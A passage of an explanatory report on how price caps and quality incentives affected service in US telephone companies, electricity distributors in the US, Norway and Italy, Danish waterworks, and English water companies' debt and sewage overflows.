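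Some plans imposed financial penalties for poor service, and others did not. New York's 1995 plan set targets for restoring service and answering customers' calls, and the company paid $46.1 million in 1996 for missing them. Illinois raised X when service was poor. For a company with $1 billion in capped revenue, raising X by a quarter of a point would reduce revenue by $2.5 million in the first year and by a similar amount in each later year, because the next cap would start from the lower price.

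### What the companies had to report

The FCC has collected figures on service quality since the mid-1980s. In 1991, when it began to cap the prices that local companies charged long-distance carriers, it extended the reporting to capped companies outside the old Bell system. Its report on 2007 tracks eight measures:

- complaints per million lines
- the share of installation appointments kept
- the time taken to install a line
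- the time taken to repair one
- the share of switches with outages
- trouble reports per thousand lines
- customers dissatisfied with installation
- customers dissatisfied with repairs

### Comparing the states

Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004), in *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality*, used state data from 1991 to 2002 to compare earnings sharing and price regulation with rate-of-return regulation. Both alternatives were associated with faster installation, fewer trouble reports and more satisfied customers, but also with more missed installation appointments and slower repairs.

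Comparing service in states with and without price caps could mislead if states with good or bad service were more likely to adopt them. Ai and colleagues therefore replaced each state's actual rule with one predicted from its politics and institutions, such as the governor's party, the size of the commission's staff and whether voters elected the commissioners. This works if those factors affect service only through the choice of rule, which is doubtful for staff size because a larger staff can also police service better. According to Noam, in *The Quality of Regulation in Regulating Quality*, New York increased its telephone staff from 25 to 95 after a service crisis around 1970, and the new staff wrote what were probably the strictest service standards in the country.

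Ai, Martinez and Sappington's *Technical Appendix to Accompany "Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality"* gives simpler estimates that use the actual rules. They are less reliable than the main ones but indicate how large the differences were. At the average level of local competition, they imply these differences from rate-of-return regulation:

| | Earnings sharing | Price regulation |
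|---|---|---|
| Installing a line, households | 0.6 working days faster | 0.8 working days faster |
| Installing a line, businesses | 0.4 working days faster | 0.4 working days faster |
| Repairing a fault, households | 5.1 hours slower | 2.0 hours slower |
| Repairing a fault, businesses | 2.9 hours slower | 0.2 hours slower |

The effect on appointments was small. Companies kept almost 99% of their installation appointments with households, and the estimates imply that price regulation led them to miss roughly three more in every thousand.

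Under rate-of-return regulation, household repairs took about 2.5 hours less at the average level of local competition than with no competition. Under price regulation, competition made almost no difference. The same was true of business repairs, and most of the effect on installation times disappeared too. Commissions had counted on competition to protect customers once they stopped controlling profits, but these estimates give little support to that expectation.

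Results in Britain were more encouraging. Sappington reports that 17% of British Telecom's payphones were out of order in 1986 and 23% in 1987, when the government allowed Mercury, a rival company, to offer payphones. By 1989 the figure was below 5%. Competition may not have been the only cause, because British Telecom also had to publish its quality figures and faced penalties for poor service.

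### Why the studies disagree

A later review, *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality* (Sappington 2003), found that some aspects of service improved under the new rules and others deteriorated. Studies disagree partly because they measured different things.

Timothy Tardiff and William Taylor's 1993 study, which Abel reviews, found that service in states with the new rules was no worse than elsewhere. But it covered only 1990, when very few states had price caps, and it combined seven aspects of service into one index, in which fewer faults could offset slower repairs. Ai and Sappington's 1998 study of the years 1992 to 1996 reported the measures separately. It found that household repairs took five hours longer under price caps, though it had repair times for only two of those years. Complaints to the state commission were 30% lower for households and 44%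 lower for businesses.

Uri (2003), in *Service Quality and the Impact of Incentive Regulation in Telecommunications*, reached the most negative conclusion, that overall quality fell between 1991 and 2000. He examined the connections that local companies provide, mainly to long-distance carriers, under the FCC's cap. That cap began for the large local companies in 1991, so his study, like the British electricity figures, has no earlier period for comparison.

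Even a careful comparison of states may credit price caps with improvements that have other causes, most likely new equipment. Shane Greenstein and colleagues estimated in 1995 that a pure price cap doubled the amount of fibre-optic cable that companies installed, while a cap with earnings sharing added almost none. Ai and Sappington (2002), in *The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry*, also found more modernisation under the new rules. Yet commissions often required that investment as a condition of the new rules, and Abel notes that most studies cannot separate what companies chose to do from what they had promised. The 2004 study controls for how modern each network was, so its finding of fewer faults does not simply reflect newer switches.

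Companies also had a reason to perform well while regulators were watching the experiment. Nebraska largely deregulated telephone prices in 1987, but basic local rates there hardly changed for twelve years. Sappington suspects that the company held them down to win looser regulation in other states. If companies kept up service quality for the same reason, studies of the early years would overstate how well price caps worked.

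The average repair may have taken longer partly because the mix of faults changed. Suppose a network has 50 switch faults a year, which take 10 hours each to repair, and 50 cable faults, which take 30. The average repair takes 20 hours. If better switches prevent 30 of the switch faults, the average rises to about 24 hours, although no repair has become slower and customers spend less total time without service. Better switches could therefore lead to both fewer trouble reports and longer average repair times, but they cannot explain why companies also missed more installation appointments.

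### Ameritech in 2000

Ameritech, the regional company for Illinois, Indiana, Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, had one of the worst service breakdowns of the period. SBC Communications, another regional company, took it over in October 1999. According to eWeek's *Ouch!* (2001), a wet spring in 2000 caused many failures in cracked and rotted cables. Some neighbourhoods waited weeks for repairs, and customers who called to complain could be on hold for an hour. Ameritech estimated that its average repair in Michigan would take 115 hours in August, compared with 25 to 28 hours in earlier years, according to a post on NANOG (2000), a mailing list for network engineers. Ohio's commission received more than 1,500 complaints in September.

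In October regulators from the five states summoned SBC's chief executive to Chicago. The company brought in crews from as far away as the East Coast, and by November complaints in Ohio had fallen to about 340, still well above normal.

Wisconsin settled with Ameritech for $10 million. Ohio imposed two penalties totalling about $11 million and used a 1953 law to stop the company paying dividends until its service met minimum standards. Illinois fined it $34 million, according to *Call forward or call waiting?* (Webber 2001). Some Illinois regulators thought that paying fines still cost Ameritech less than repairing its network. The company said it had hired more than 1,000 technicians, and if each cost $50,000 a year, together they would cost more every year than the whole Illinois fine. Commissioner Edward Hurley complained that the state's budget office called every month to ask how much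 Ameritech would be paying.

Consumer advocates in Indiana and regulators in three other states blamed the service crisis on the price plans that Ameritech had lobbied for in the mid-1990s. These plans let the company keep what it saved on upkeep, which raised its profits and made it more attractive to a buyer. Mike Mullett of the Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana, which had at first supported the plans, called them "a root cause". Ameritech blamed the weather, rising demand and a rise in retirements from about 1% of technicians a year to 10%. But the chairman of the Illinois commission said the company had kept offering employees money to leave even as the staff shortage became critical.

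The timing weakens the case against the price plans. In late 1995 the technicians' union gave regulators photographs and statistics on thousands of defects, and estimated that the equipment around Dayton, Ohio, could take ten years to restore. Ohio had abandoned rate-of-return regulation only that year, so most of the neglect there must have begun under the old rule. That is consistent with theory, since a company under rate-of-return regulation earns no return on maintenance. New York Telephone's crisis around 1970 also happened under rate-of-return regulation. Noam attributes it to poor forecasts of demand, maintenance problems and a shortage of skilled staff.

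The takeover is another possible cause. In the appendix to the 2004 study, a variable that seems to mark the first year after a merger is associated with household repairs taking 6.3 hours longer, a larger effect than that of either price rule. Ameritech's crisis probably accounts for some of that. The price plans may well have made the neglect worse by letting the company keep the savings longer, but the same managers ran operations in all five states, so comparing those states cannot show how much.

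### How well the multitask model fits

The multitask model predicts that a company that keeps more of its savings will neglect work it isn't paid for. Repairs fit this prediction best because they take a lot of labour and bring in no extra revenue. A new line earns money as soon as it is connected, so a company has good reason to install it quickly. Short-staffed companies might well install lines sooner on average and still miss more appointments.

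The effect of earnings sharing is harder to explain. In the simple estimates, the repair delay for households was 5.1 hours under earnings sharing and 2.0 hours under price regulation. If the incentive to cut costs were the main cause of slower repairs, the delay should have been longer under price regulation, where that incentive is stronger.

The fall in faults and complaints suggests that some cost-cutting also improved service. A digital switch that breaks down less often needs fewer technicians and serves customers better. But equipment improved while repairs became slower, the reverse of what Kidokoro predicted for investment and effort. The investment that commissions demanded in return for looser regulation probably explains much of the difference.

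Ameritech's case also shows that a company can neglect its network for a long time before its service figures get worse. In Michigan, repairs took about a day on average until the crisis, although the union had been warning regulators about understaffing and worn equipment since 1995. The FCC measured how often lines failed and how soon the company repaired them, but not the condition of the cables.

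## Power companies and waterworks in the United States, Norway, Italy and Denmark

American electricity distributors had longer power cuts under incentive plans than under cost-of-service regulation, but plans with quality standards did better than those without. Norway and Italy put a price on power cuts, and there is some evidence that companies invested more as a result. Denmark capped the prices of its larger waterworks in 2011 and left the smaller ones under the old rule. Water quality improved at least as much at the capped companies as at the others.

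### American distributors with and without quality standards

Each American state regulates its own electricity distributors, so economists can compare companies under different rules, as they did with telephone companies. In a 2010 comparison, Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka found that customers spent longer without power under incentive plans than under cost-of-service regulation, and that quality standards reduced this difference.

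Maintenance is a likely reason. Utilities that spent more on it had shorter power cuts, and Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) found weak evidence that quality standards led to more maintenance spending, according to Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi's *Incentives to Quality and Investment* (2016). But the 2010 study recorded only whether a utility had standards, so a standard with a trivial fine counted the same as one that put millions at stake.

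*The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, a student paper by Malla, compared 62 American utilities in 19 states from 1998 to 2011. By the end, 21 of them had standards with penalties or rewards attached. The average customer of a utility with standards lost 108 minutes of supply a year, 25% less than the 144 minutes lost by customers of utilities without them. After allowing for each utility's size, customer density, sales per customer and share of underground lines, Malla estimated that standards reduced the time lost by a little under 4%, and found no significant effect on the number of cuts. Most of the 25% gap therefore seems to reflect other differences between the utilities.

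Even the 4% is uncertain, because Malla's method assumes that other differences between utilities are unrelated to whether they have standards. A state may adopt standards because its network is unreliable, which would hide some of their effect. A strict commission may also supervise utilities more closely in other ways, which would exaggerate the effect of its standards.

Studies of other countries found larger effects. *The effects of network regulation on electricity supply security* covered 27 countries from 1999 to 2013 and estimated that customers spent 16% less time without power when the regulator paid for results than under plain incentive schemes. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) examined 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean. After regulators introduced payments for quality, time without power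 fell by an average of 40% and the number of outages by 45%. These before-and-after figures also include the effect of anything else that improved the networks in the same years. Unreliable networks may also have more cheap improvements left to make, so the true effect could still be larger there than in the United States.

### Norway's deduction for undelivered electricity

Since 2001 the Norwegian regulator has reduced each network company's allowed revenue by the value of the electricity that customers would have used during power cuts. If a cut leaves 5,000 kilowatt-hours undelivered and the value is 50 kroner per kilowatt-hour, the company loses 250,000 kroner. The value per kilowatt-hour comes from surveys of what power cuts cost customers, and is higher for businesses than for households.

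Norway's scheme counts the energy not supplied, whereas the British scheme counts the customers affected, so in Britain a factory and a flat that lose power for an hour add equally to the company's total. In Norway the factory costs the company far more, which gives the company more reason to protect the factory's line.

By Ovaere's figures, Norway also meets his condition of equal shares, because the company bears 0.6 of an improvement's cost and receives 0.6 of what customers save. If an improvement costs 10 and would save customers 12, the company pays 6 and gains 7.2, so it goes ahead. If the improvement would save customers only 8, the company would gain 4.8, so it rightly does not go ahead.

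Rahmatallah Poudineh and Tooraj Jamasb studied how Norwegian distributors responded to the deduction. Cambini and colleagues report that Poudineh and Jamasb found in 2015 that the cost of undelivered energy helped to explain how much companies invested, but that the investment was mainly corrective, a response to power cuts in the same period. This makes it hard to isolate the deduction's influence. A storm that brings down a line increases the deduction and also forces the company to buy a new line, so the deduction and investment would rise together even if managers ignored the deduction.

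Norway has no comparison group either, because the deduction applied to all network companies from the same date. As in Britain, a fall in power cuts after the scheme began could be due to better equipment or milder weather.

### Italy's payments by district

The Italian energy regulator has paid for reliability since 2000. It divides the country into more than 300 districts and compares the minutes that the average customer loses in each with a target:

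payment = (target − actual minutes) × (€0.18 × household load + €0.36 × other load)

The loads are annual averages in kilowatts. The two rates come from a customer survey and work out to €10.80 per undelivered kilowatt-hour for households and €21.60 for everyone else. In a district where households use 10,000 kilowatts on average and other customers 20,000, each minute is worth €9,000, so a company that beats its target by five minutes earns €45,000. As in Britain, exceptional storms don't count. Since 2008 Italy has also paid companies for reducing the number of interruptions, including those under three minutes, which Ofgem leaves out.

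The targets tighten every year until a district reaches a national standard for places of similar population density. The schedule allowed 12 years from 2004, so the worst districts have to improve fastest. Italians pay the same distribution tariff wherever they live, so the regulator reasoned that they should get the same service.

Italy's price cap covers only running costs, which the regulator required to fall by 3.5% a year from 2004 to 2007 and by 1.9% a year from 2008. Customers pay in full for depreciation and a return on capital, which the regulator set at 6.8% in the first period and 7% in the second. The company is therefore under a price cap for its repair crews and under rate-of-return regulation for its switches and cables, which gives it a strong incentive to meet its reliability targets by buying equipment.

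### How Enel responded to rewards and penalties

Cambini and colleagues studied Enel Distribuzione, the part of the former state monopoly that delivers 86% of Italy's electricity. The regulator gave them data on the accounts, equipment and quality payments of each of its 115 zones from 2004 to 2009. Each zone's managers make their own spending decisions, so the researchers could treat the zones almost as separate companies. Over the six years, Enel received about €620 million in rewards and paid about €20 million in penalties. Customers paid the difference, which was only about €2 a year for the average household.

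The researchers first checked that spending could reduce power cuts. The average customer lost power for 56 minutes a year. Putting one more percentage point of a zone's lines underground was associated with two to four fewer minutes without power. Doubling the number of Petersen coils, devices that limit the current when a line faults to earth, was associated with about three fewer. Higher running costs were associated with more minutes without power, probably because repairing faults costs money.

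They then used a Granger test to find out whether the payments came before the investment. They tested whether a zone's past payments improved a forecast of its investment based on past investment alone, and then ran the same test in reverse. Past payments helped to predict capital spending, mostly after two years, but past capital spending did not help to predict payments. The payments had no consistent effect on running costs.

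The order of events supports the idea that the payments influenced investment, but a Granger test shows only that one variable helps to predict another. The reverse result is a little harder to explain, because investment that shortened power cuts should have led to higher payments later. Perhaps the tightening targets cancelled the gain, or most of the money went on equipment for other purposes, such as connecting new customers.

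Finally, the researchers allowed for each zone's sales growth and cash flow, and looked at rewards and penalties separately.

| Minutes lost per customer a year | Rewards as share of investment | Penalties as share of investment | Link with next year's investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32 | 22.8% | almost none | Higher after rewards |
| 32 to 47.7 | 18.3% | 0.1% | None found |
| 47.7 to 73.9 | 12.8% | 0.8% | None found |
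| 73.9 or more | 9.5% | 1.9% | Higher after penalties |

In the most reliable zones, each extra euro of reward was associated with about €0.40 more investment the following year, compared with about €1.50 for each extra euro of penalty in the least reliable zones. The second estimate is uncertain because it comes from 86 yearly observations on 36 zones and is significant only at the 10% level.

Cambini and colleagues suggest that regulators might save money by paying only the best and worst zones, or by paying once in each regulatory period, but their evidence does not support going that far. They measured how managers reacted to the previous year's payment, but a manager who expects to earn €9,000 for every minute saved next year has a reason to invest whatever happened last year. Zones in the middle may have invested for that reason, and the study would not have detected it because the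 scheme covered every zone, leaving none for comparison. If the regulator stopped paying those zones, they might invest less.

### Denmark's price cap above a size threshold

Denmark has more than 2,000 water companies, some of which serve only a dozen rural households. Municipalities or customers own them, and the law bars the companies from paying out profits. Until 2011 they could collect no more than they spent. Two official reports in 2003 and 2004 found them inefficient, and a 2009 law put companies that sell more than 200,000 cubic metres a year under an RPI-X price cap from 2011. Smaller companies kept the old rule, because the government thought the paperwork would cost them too much for the savings the cap might bring.

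Between 2011 and 2016 the regulator lowered the caps by a total of more than 400 million kroner, about 14% of the capped companies' production costs in 2016. More than half of the reduction came in 2012. In *Economic regulation results in lower water prices*, the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority estimates that large companies would otherwise charge 13 to 17% more.

The size threshold put similar companies under different rules. A company that sells 210,000 cubic metres a year probably has much the same pipes, wells and staff as one that sells 190,000, but only the larger one came under the cap. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Price cap regulation and water quality* (2022) used this to test whether the cap had lowered quality. Few companies are that close to the threshold, so the study compared 113 capped companies that extracted less than 500,000 cubic metres a year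 with 282 uncapped ones that extracted more than 100,000.

It then used a method that economists call difference-in-differences:

effect of the cap = change at capped companies − change at uncapped companies

Suppose the share of water samples that fail a test falls from 12% to 6% at the capped companies and from 12% to 8% at the others. Subtracting the second change from the first removes anything that affected both groups, such as better testing or a wet year. The effect of the cap is then −2 percentage points, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

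The researchers measured quality as the share of water samples in which coliform bacteria, *E. coli*, enterococci or the total bacterial count exceeded the legal limit. Leaky pipes or similar faults were the usual cause. Independent laboratories reported the results directly to a national database, so the companies could not alter them. Before the cap, 12% of samples failed in both groups.

The failure rate fell in both groups after 2011, but it fell further at the capped companies. When every sample counted equally, the cap reduced failures by a statistically significant 2.6 percentage points, about a fifth of the starting rate. When every company counted equally, the estimated reduction was 1.7 points and was not significant. The yearly estimates all favoured the cap, but only one of the six after 2011 was significant. Narrowing or widening the range of company sizes made little difference.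 The cap therefore probably did not make the water worse, and may have made it slightly better.

The authority that published the study also houses the Danish Water Regulatory Authority, which regulates the companies, so it had an interest in the result. The use of independent laboratories limits that concern. A bigger limitation is that a company can postpone replacing its mains and still pass its bacterial tests for years, and the data end in 2016. Among large companies, leakage fell after 2011, and those with lower costs tended to have fewer burst pipes and interruptions. But all of those companies were under the cap, so there was no uncapped group to compare them with.

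### What the four cases establish about cause

Denmark provides the best causal evidence because the government decided which companies to cap based on their size, not on how well they served their customers. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka had no comparable rule to rely on, since states choose their own regulations and may do so because of the service their customers get.

But the Danish companies, unlike English water companies, had no owners collecting dividends. The cap forced them to spend less, but nobody could profit from further cuts, and managers who answer to their own customers may have cut waste before they cut testing or repairs. The companies also had to meet legal limits on bacteria, which come under the Danish Environmental Protection Agency and apply to capped and uncapped companies alike, as the authority explains in *Water Regulation*. The study therefore shows that pressure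 on costs need not harm a kind of quality that someone else measures and enforces, but it cannot show how a profit-seeking company would treat quality that nobody checks.

The American results are more relevant to profit-seeking companies, and they agree with the theory. Power cuts were longer under plans without standards, as one would expect if managers saved on maintenance. The evidence makes that explanation likely but does not prove it, because the states being compared chose their own rules.

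The evidence from Italy and Norway shows little about price caps, because the rules there did not differ between companies in a way that would allow a comparison. It is more useful on quality payments. Enel ran all the Italian zones under the same cap, so neither ownership nor the cap can explain why investment rose after penalties in some zones and not in others. The extra spending also went into equipment, whose cost Enel could pass on to customers. There was no detectable increase in running costs, which it could not pass on. A regulator that paid for reliability under a cap on total spending might get more tree-cutting and fewer new cables for the same payment.

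## English water companies: price caps, debt and sewage

England's water companies have operated under price caps since the government privatised them in 1989. Their drinking water is among the best in the world, and the sea at many beaches is much cleaner than it was. But the companies discharged untreated sewage into rivers far more often than the public knew, and some borrowed so heavily that Thames Water, the largest, has been close to insolvency since 2024. The caps contributed to both failures. They rewarded owners for borrowing, and the quality payments that Ofwat, the water regulator, introduced in 2014 did little about the outlets that release the sewage.

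### A sale without debt

The government sold ten regional companies that supply water and treat sewage, nine in England and one in Wales. It wanted private money partly because Britain was breaking European environmental rules. To attract investors, it cancelled £4.9 billion of the companies' debt, gave them £1.5 billion in cash (the "green dowry") and granted them £7.7 billion in tax allowances, according to the Independent Water Commission's *Call for Evidence* (2025). The British and Welsh governments set up this commission in October 2024, under Sir Jon Cunliffe, to recommend reforms.

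The companies' original price cap was RPI + K. K was usually positive because they had treatment works to build, so bills could rise faster than inflation. Ofwat now resets the cap every five years and since 2014 has limited total revenue instead of prices. It estimates what an efficient company would spend, with a "base" allowance for running and maintaining the network and an "enhancement" allowance for new works. It then adds a return on the asset base, which it first valued at roughly the companies' market value rather than the value of their pipes and treatment works. As with Ofgem's totex sharing, a company keeps part of any savings.

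In the 1990s the companies spent about £44.4 billion (in 2022–23 prices) on enhancement, much of it on coastal and urban treatment works that European directives required. Leakage fell by more than 30% between 1994–95 and 1998–99, after a severe drought drew attention to it. Fewer homes had low water pressure or sewage flooding.

Progress then slowed. Enhancement spending in the next decade was £29.5 billion, a third less than in the previous one, although the commission describes the fall as about 20%. The companies caused 15% fewer serious pollution incidents in 2019 than in 2009, but more incidents overall. About a trillion litres of water still leak each year, according to Left Foot Forward's *Public ownership is the only way to save the water industry* (2025), an opinion article on a left-wing news site.

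### Why owners gained from borrowing

Ofwat does not pay each company its actual financing costs. It imagines a company with a standard balance of debt and equity and gives every company the same return:

allowed return = gearing × cost of debt + (1 − gearing) × cost of equity

Gearing is debt as a share of the asset base. In its 2014 review, Ofwat assumed gearing of 62.5%, a cost of debt of 3.39% and a cost of equity of 6.48%, all before inflation, which gives an allowed return of 4.55%. Suppose a company has an asset base of 1,000 and can borrow at the rate Ofwat assumed:

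| | Debt of 625 | Debt of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed return | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Interest at 3.39% | 21.2 | 27.1 |
| Left for shareholders | 24.3 | 18.4 |
| Shareholders' stake | 375 | 200 |
| Return on their stake | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| Left for shareholders after an unexpected cost of 20 | 4.3 | −1.6 |

The owners can borrow the extra 175, pay it to themselves as a dividend and earn 9.2% instead of 6.5% on the money they leave in. Customers' bills stay the same, but an unexpected cost of 20 would now push their water company into loss.

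Lenders usually charge more as gearing rises, and in this example the owners' gain would disappear if the interest rate on the 800 reached about 4.1%. Shareholders also bear more risk, so part of the extra return only compensates them for it. But interest reduces a company's tax bill, and investors may reasonably doubt that any government would let a water company stop operating. The commission cites the economist Dieter Helm's criticism that a single return for debt and equity encourages borrowing.

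Inflation-linked debt added another risk. Ofwat raises the asset base with inflation, so a company can match it with loans whose balance also rises with inflation. But many of the companies' loans followed RPI, and in 2020 Ofwat began moving the asset base to CPIH, which usually rises more slowly. If RPI inflation is 13% and CPIH inflation is 9%, roughly as in the year to March 2023, a debt of 800 grows to 904 while an asset base of 1,000 grows to 1,090. The shareholders' stake falls from 200 to 186 even if the company has met all its targets. The actual effect was smaller because part of the asset base still followed RPI until 2025.

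### Takeovers and dividends

Until 1995 the government held a "golden share" in each company, which stopped any investor from controlling more than 15% of the votes. Takeovers began once the government gave up these shares, and by 2008 only three of the English water and sewerage companies were still on the stock market. Average gearing rose from 4% in 1991 to 72% in 2009 and was still 70% in 2024. Gearing reached about 90% at Anglian Water and 95% at Southern Water in the late 2000s, and at Thames it was above 80% for most of the last decade.

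Kemble Water, a consortium led by the Australian bank Macquarie, bought Thames in 2006. Thames then lent its parent company more than £1 billion, which the parent used to help pay a dividend to its shareholders. Ofwat approved the restructuring. In 2007 it wrote that capital structures were "essentially a matter for companies and the markets", and in 2011 it still maintained that equity investors would bear the risk. It stopped publishing yearly reports on the companies' finances in 2009 and resumed only in 2015.

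Campaigners argue that owners borrowed to pay themselves dividends. Left Foot Forward puts dividends since privatisation at £85 billion, while the commission puts them at £52.8 billion. The commission's figure is not adjusted for inflation, which may explain much of the difference. Surfers Against Sewage calculates in its *Shortened Water Commission MP Briefing* (2025) that shareholders have withdrawn £4.8 billion of the £8.2 billion they originally invested, in 2023 prices.

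The commission found the evidence less clear. By 2024 the industry owed £69.5 billion, but its asset base had grown from £6.7 billion to £99.3 billion, so borrowing had not outpaced assets overall. This comparison favours the owners, because the asset base rises with inflation even without new investment. Between 2000 and 2010, debt grew by more than the asset base across the industry. The excess was £1.2 billion at Anglian, £1 billion at Southern and £0.5 billion at Thames. The shareholders' stake in those companies must have shrunk, so some of the borrowing probably paid for dividends.

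From 2000 to 2024, dividends averaged 8.9% of the shareholders' stake, about half a percentage point less than the return Ofwat allowed, including inflation. Over the whole period, owners as a group therefore did not take more than the regulator intended, although dividends reached 19% in 2007.

### Storm overflows

Many English sewers carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipe. When heavy rain fills the pipe, an overflow releases the mixture into a river or the sea to keep it from backing up into homes. England has more than 14,000 of these overflows, and the Environment Agency regulates each one, according to the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025). A permit generally allows a discharge only when rain or melting snow has exceeded the system's capacity, and a treatment works must keep treating a set flow while it discharges. A discharge in dry weather is normally illegal.

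For many years regulators could not tell how often overflows released untreated sewage. The Environment Agency had taken its own samples of treated sewage, but from 2009 it relied on the companies to sample and report. Those samples measured how well a treatment plant cleaned sewage and did not record releases from overflows. Few permits required overflow monitors, and only about 7% of overflows had one in 2010. In 2013 the government told the companies to install them, and all overflows had one by the end of 2023.

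The Environment Agency counted 301,091 spills lasting about 1.75 million hours in 2022, a dry year, and 464,056 lasting about 3.6 million hours in 2023, a wet one. The total was again about 3.6 million hours in 2024, an average of almost 11 days per overflow. The agency counts a discharge of up to 12 hours as one spill and each further 24 hours as another. The monitors record how long an overflow runs, but not how much sewage it releases or whether the discharge was legal.

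Penalties came years after the breaches. In 2021 a court fined Southern Water £90 million for thousands of illegal discharges between 2010 and 2015. In 2025 Ofwat fined Thames Water £104.5 million over its sewage works and another £18.2 million over its dividends. The Environment Agency had also been investigating the industry since 2021, and some companies and investors complained to the commission that the two regulators applied different standards.

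### Why the quality payments missed the overflows

Ofwat calls its quality payments outcome delivery incentives. At first, companies asked panels of customers how much they valued improvements such as less leakage, and the payments were based on their answers.

Many of Ofwat's targets were too easy, as Ofgem's early targets for power cuts had been. Companies met a quarter of their commitments four years ahead of schedule, and nine of the 17 earned a net reward. In 2019 Ofwat set tougher targets, relied less on customer panels and increased the rewards and penalties, and companies then paid significant penalties. Customer satisfaction still fell, with the average score on Ofwat's customer service measure dropping from 81.62 in 2020–21 to 75.74 in 2023–24. The same six companies had the lowest scores every year.

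Ofwat's incentives left out sewage overflows partly because nobody had reliable figures on which to base a payment when Ofwat designed them. Before 2014 Ofwat checked in detail what companies had built and spent, but after a 2011 government review it switched to judging results and checked less. It did not routinely inspect treatment works, the Environment Agency looked only at whether they met their permits, and no regulator had a full picture of the condition of the sewers. A company could therefore save money on sewers for years before any measure with a payment attached got worse.

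Payments tied to performance also gave companies a reason to misreport. Ofwat found in 2019 that Southern had manipulated its sewage sampling and so avoided penalties under the price control. Southern agreed to pay £126 million, nearly all of it as rebates to customers.

Even honest reporting gave an incomplete picture of companies' performance. Parliament's Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee noted in *Reforming the water sector* (2026) that companies' compliance with the Environment Agency's yearly assessment had improved since 2011. United Utilities earned the agency's top rating for 2023, when it recorded more spills than any other company. Its wet region and many combined sewers help explain the spills, but they still matter to people who swim there.

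In its 2024 review, Ofwat introduced financial rewards for companies that reduce sewage spills. It also introduced price control deliverables like Ofgem's, though these cover only about 38% of spending.

### Owners, regulators or the rain

If owners' dividends were the main cause of poor service, companies without profit-seeking owners should do better. Ratings for 2023–24 (the environmental stars are for 2023) fit that idea only loosely:

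| Company | Owners | Ofwat's view of its finances | Environmental stars (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severn Trent | Stock market | Standard | 4 |
| United Utilities | Stock market | Standard | 4 |
| Wessex | Private | Elevated concern | 4 |
| South West | Stock market | Standard | 2 |
| Southern | Private | Action required | 2 |
| Thames | Private | Action required | 2 |
| Dŵr Cymru Welsh Water | Not for profit | Standard | 2 |

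Dŵr Cymru has paid no dividends to shareholders since 2001 and has cut its gearing from 89% to 61%, but its environmental rating is no better than Thames's. Heavy borrowing did leave Thames and Southern with less room to absorb higher costs and penalties. But the commission acknowledges that ten companies are too few to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of geography and management.

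The companies blame Ofwat for keeping bills too low. After inflation, bills have fallen nearly every year since 2014, and ministers encouraged this. Ofwat also sets the base allowance mainly from past spending, which can make underspending permanent. If a company needs 120 a year to maintain its sewers but spends only 100, because the cap was tight or because it kept the difference, Ofwat sees a cost of 100 and allows about 100 a year for the next five years. Thames says decisions like this have left it with an "asset health deficit".

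Lower bills need not mean less maintenance. Ofwat cut the allowed return from 5.62% in its 2009 review to 2.96% in 2019 as interest rates fell. That saves customers about £27 a year for every £1,000 of a company's asset base, without taking anything from repairs. The campaign group Surfers Against Sewage also reports that some companies left money unspent, with Yorkshire Water spending just 20% of its budget for improving sewage works and South West Water 39%. The companies might have been planning to catch up, but these figures do not suggest that a lack of money was the only obstacle.

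Rain affects the number of spills recorded each year. The count rose by about half between 2022 and 2023, and only part of that rise came from the new monitors. A growing population and more paved ground also fill the sewers sooner. These pressures explain why old sewers need more capacity, but they don't explain why companies went so long without adding it or excuse illegal discharges in dry weather.

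Drinking water is a useful comparison because the same companies supply it under the same price caps and for the same owners. The Drinking Water Inspectorate has only 58 staff, but tap water must meet legal limits that laboratories can check. Beaches improved after European rules set standards for bathing water and the price caps included money to meet them. The Danish waterworks also maintained a kind of quality that someone else measured. Rivers had environmental standards too, but for years nobody recorded how often most overflows discharged into them. Weak monitoring and enforcement probably did the most to let the sewage problem last, but sewers are also much harder to inspect than tap water and expensive to replace.

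Other accounts spread the blame more widely. In its statement on the Independent Water Commission's report, the Rivers Trust, a conservation charity, blamed low bills, confusing regulation and the neglect of other polluters (Woodard, 2025). Water UK, the companies' trade association, agreed in its response that the system had not been working and called fundamental change "long overdue" (Anglian Water, 2025).

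Ofwat has said that Thames Water got into difficulty partly because it had "too much debt". Until 2021, Ofwat could not change a company's licence without the company's consent, which limited what it could do about borrowing.

### The 2024 review and the appeals

In its review for 2025 to 2030, Ofwat allowed about £104 billion of spending, including almost £12 billion for storm overflows. It raised the allowed return to 4.03% and lowered the assumed gearing to 55%. It also told companies that gearing above 70% was too high for long-term resilience, but that limit is guidance and does not appear in their licences. Average bills rose by £123 in the first year.

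Six companies, the most ever, appealed to the Competition and Markets Authority for more money. Thames put its appeal on hold while it sought new investors. In October 2025 the authority provisionally allowed the other five about a fifth of the extra £2.7 billion they had requested.

### New laws and the end of Ofwat

The Water (Special Measures) Act 2025 lets Ofwat block managers' bonuses in some circumstances and set standards of fitness for senior managers, and companies cannot appeal against these rules. It also provides for automatic fines and makes managers who conceal sewage spills criminally liable.

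According to *What is the Cunliffe Report?*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Cunliffe review made 88 recommendations in July 2025. The main one was to merge Ofwat, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the water functions of the Environment Agency and Natural England into a single regulator for England. The new regulator's supervisors would know each company well, so its decisions would depend less on statistical comparisons between companies. The review also proposed ring-fencing enough money for maintenance and letting the regulator block changes of ownership.

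Ministers had ruled out nationalisation before the review began. The People's Commission on the Water Sector (2025) criticised this restriction because it kept the review from considering other forms of ownership.

The government accepted many of the recommendations in a white paper in January 2026. By early November it had not presented a Water Bill to Parliament, and Ofwat was still operating. The EFRA Committee supports the merger only tentatively, because a supervisor that works closely with companies may come to share their point of view. It wants the new framework in place by 2030.

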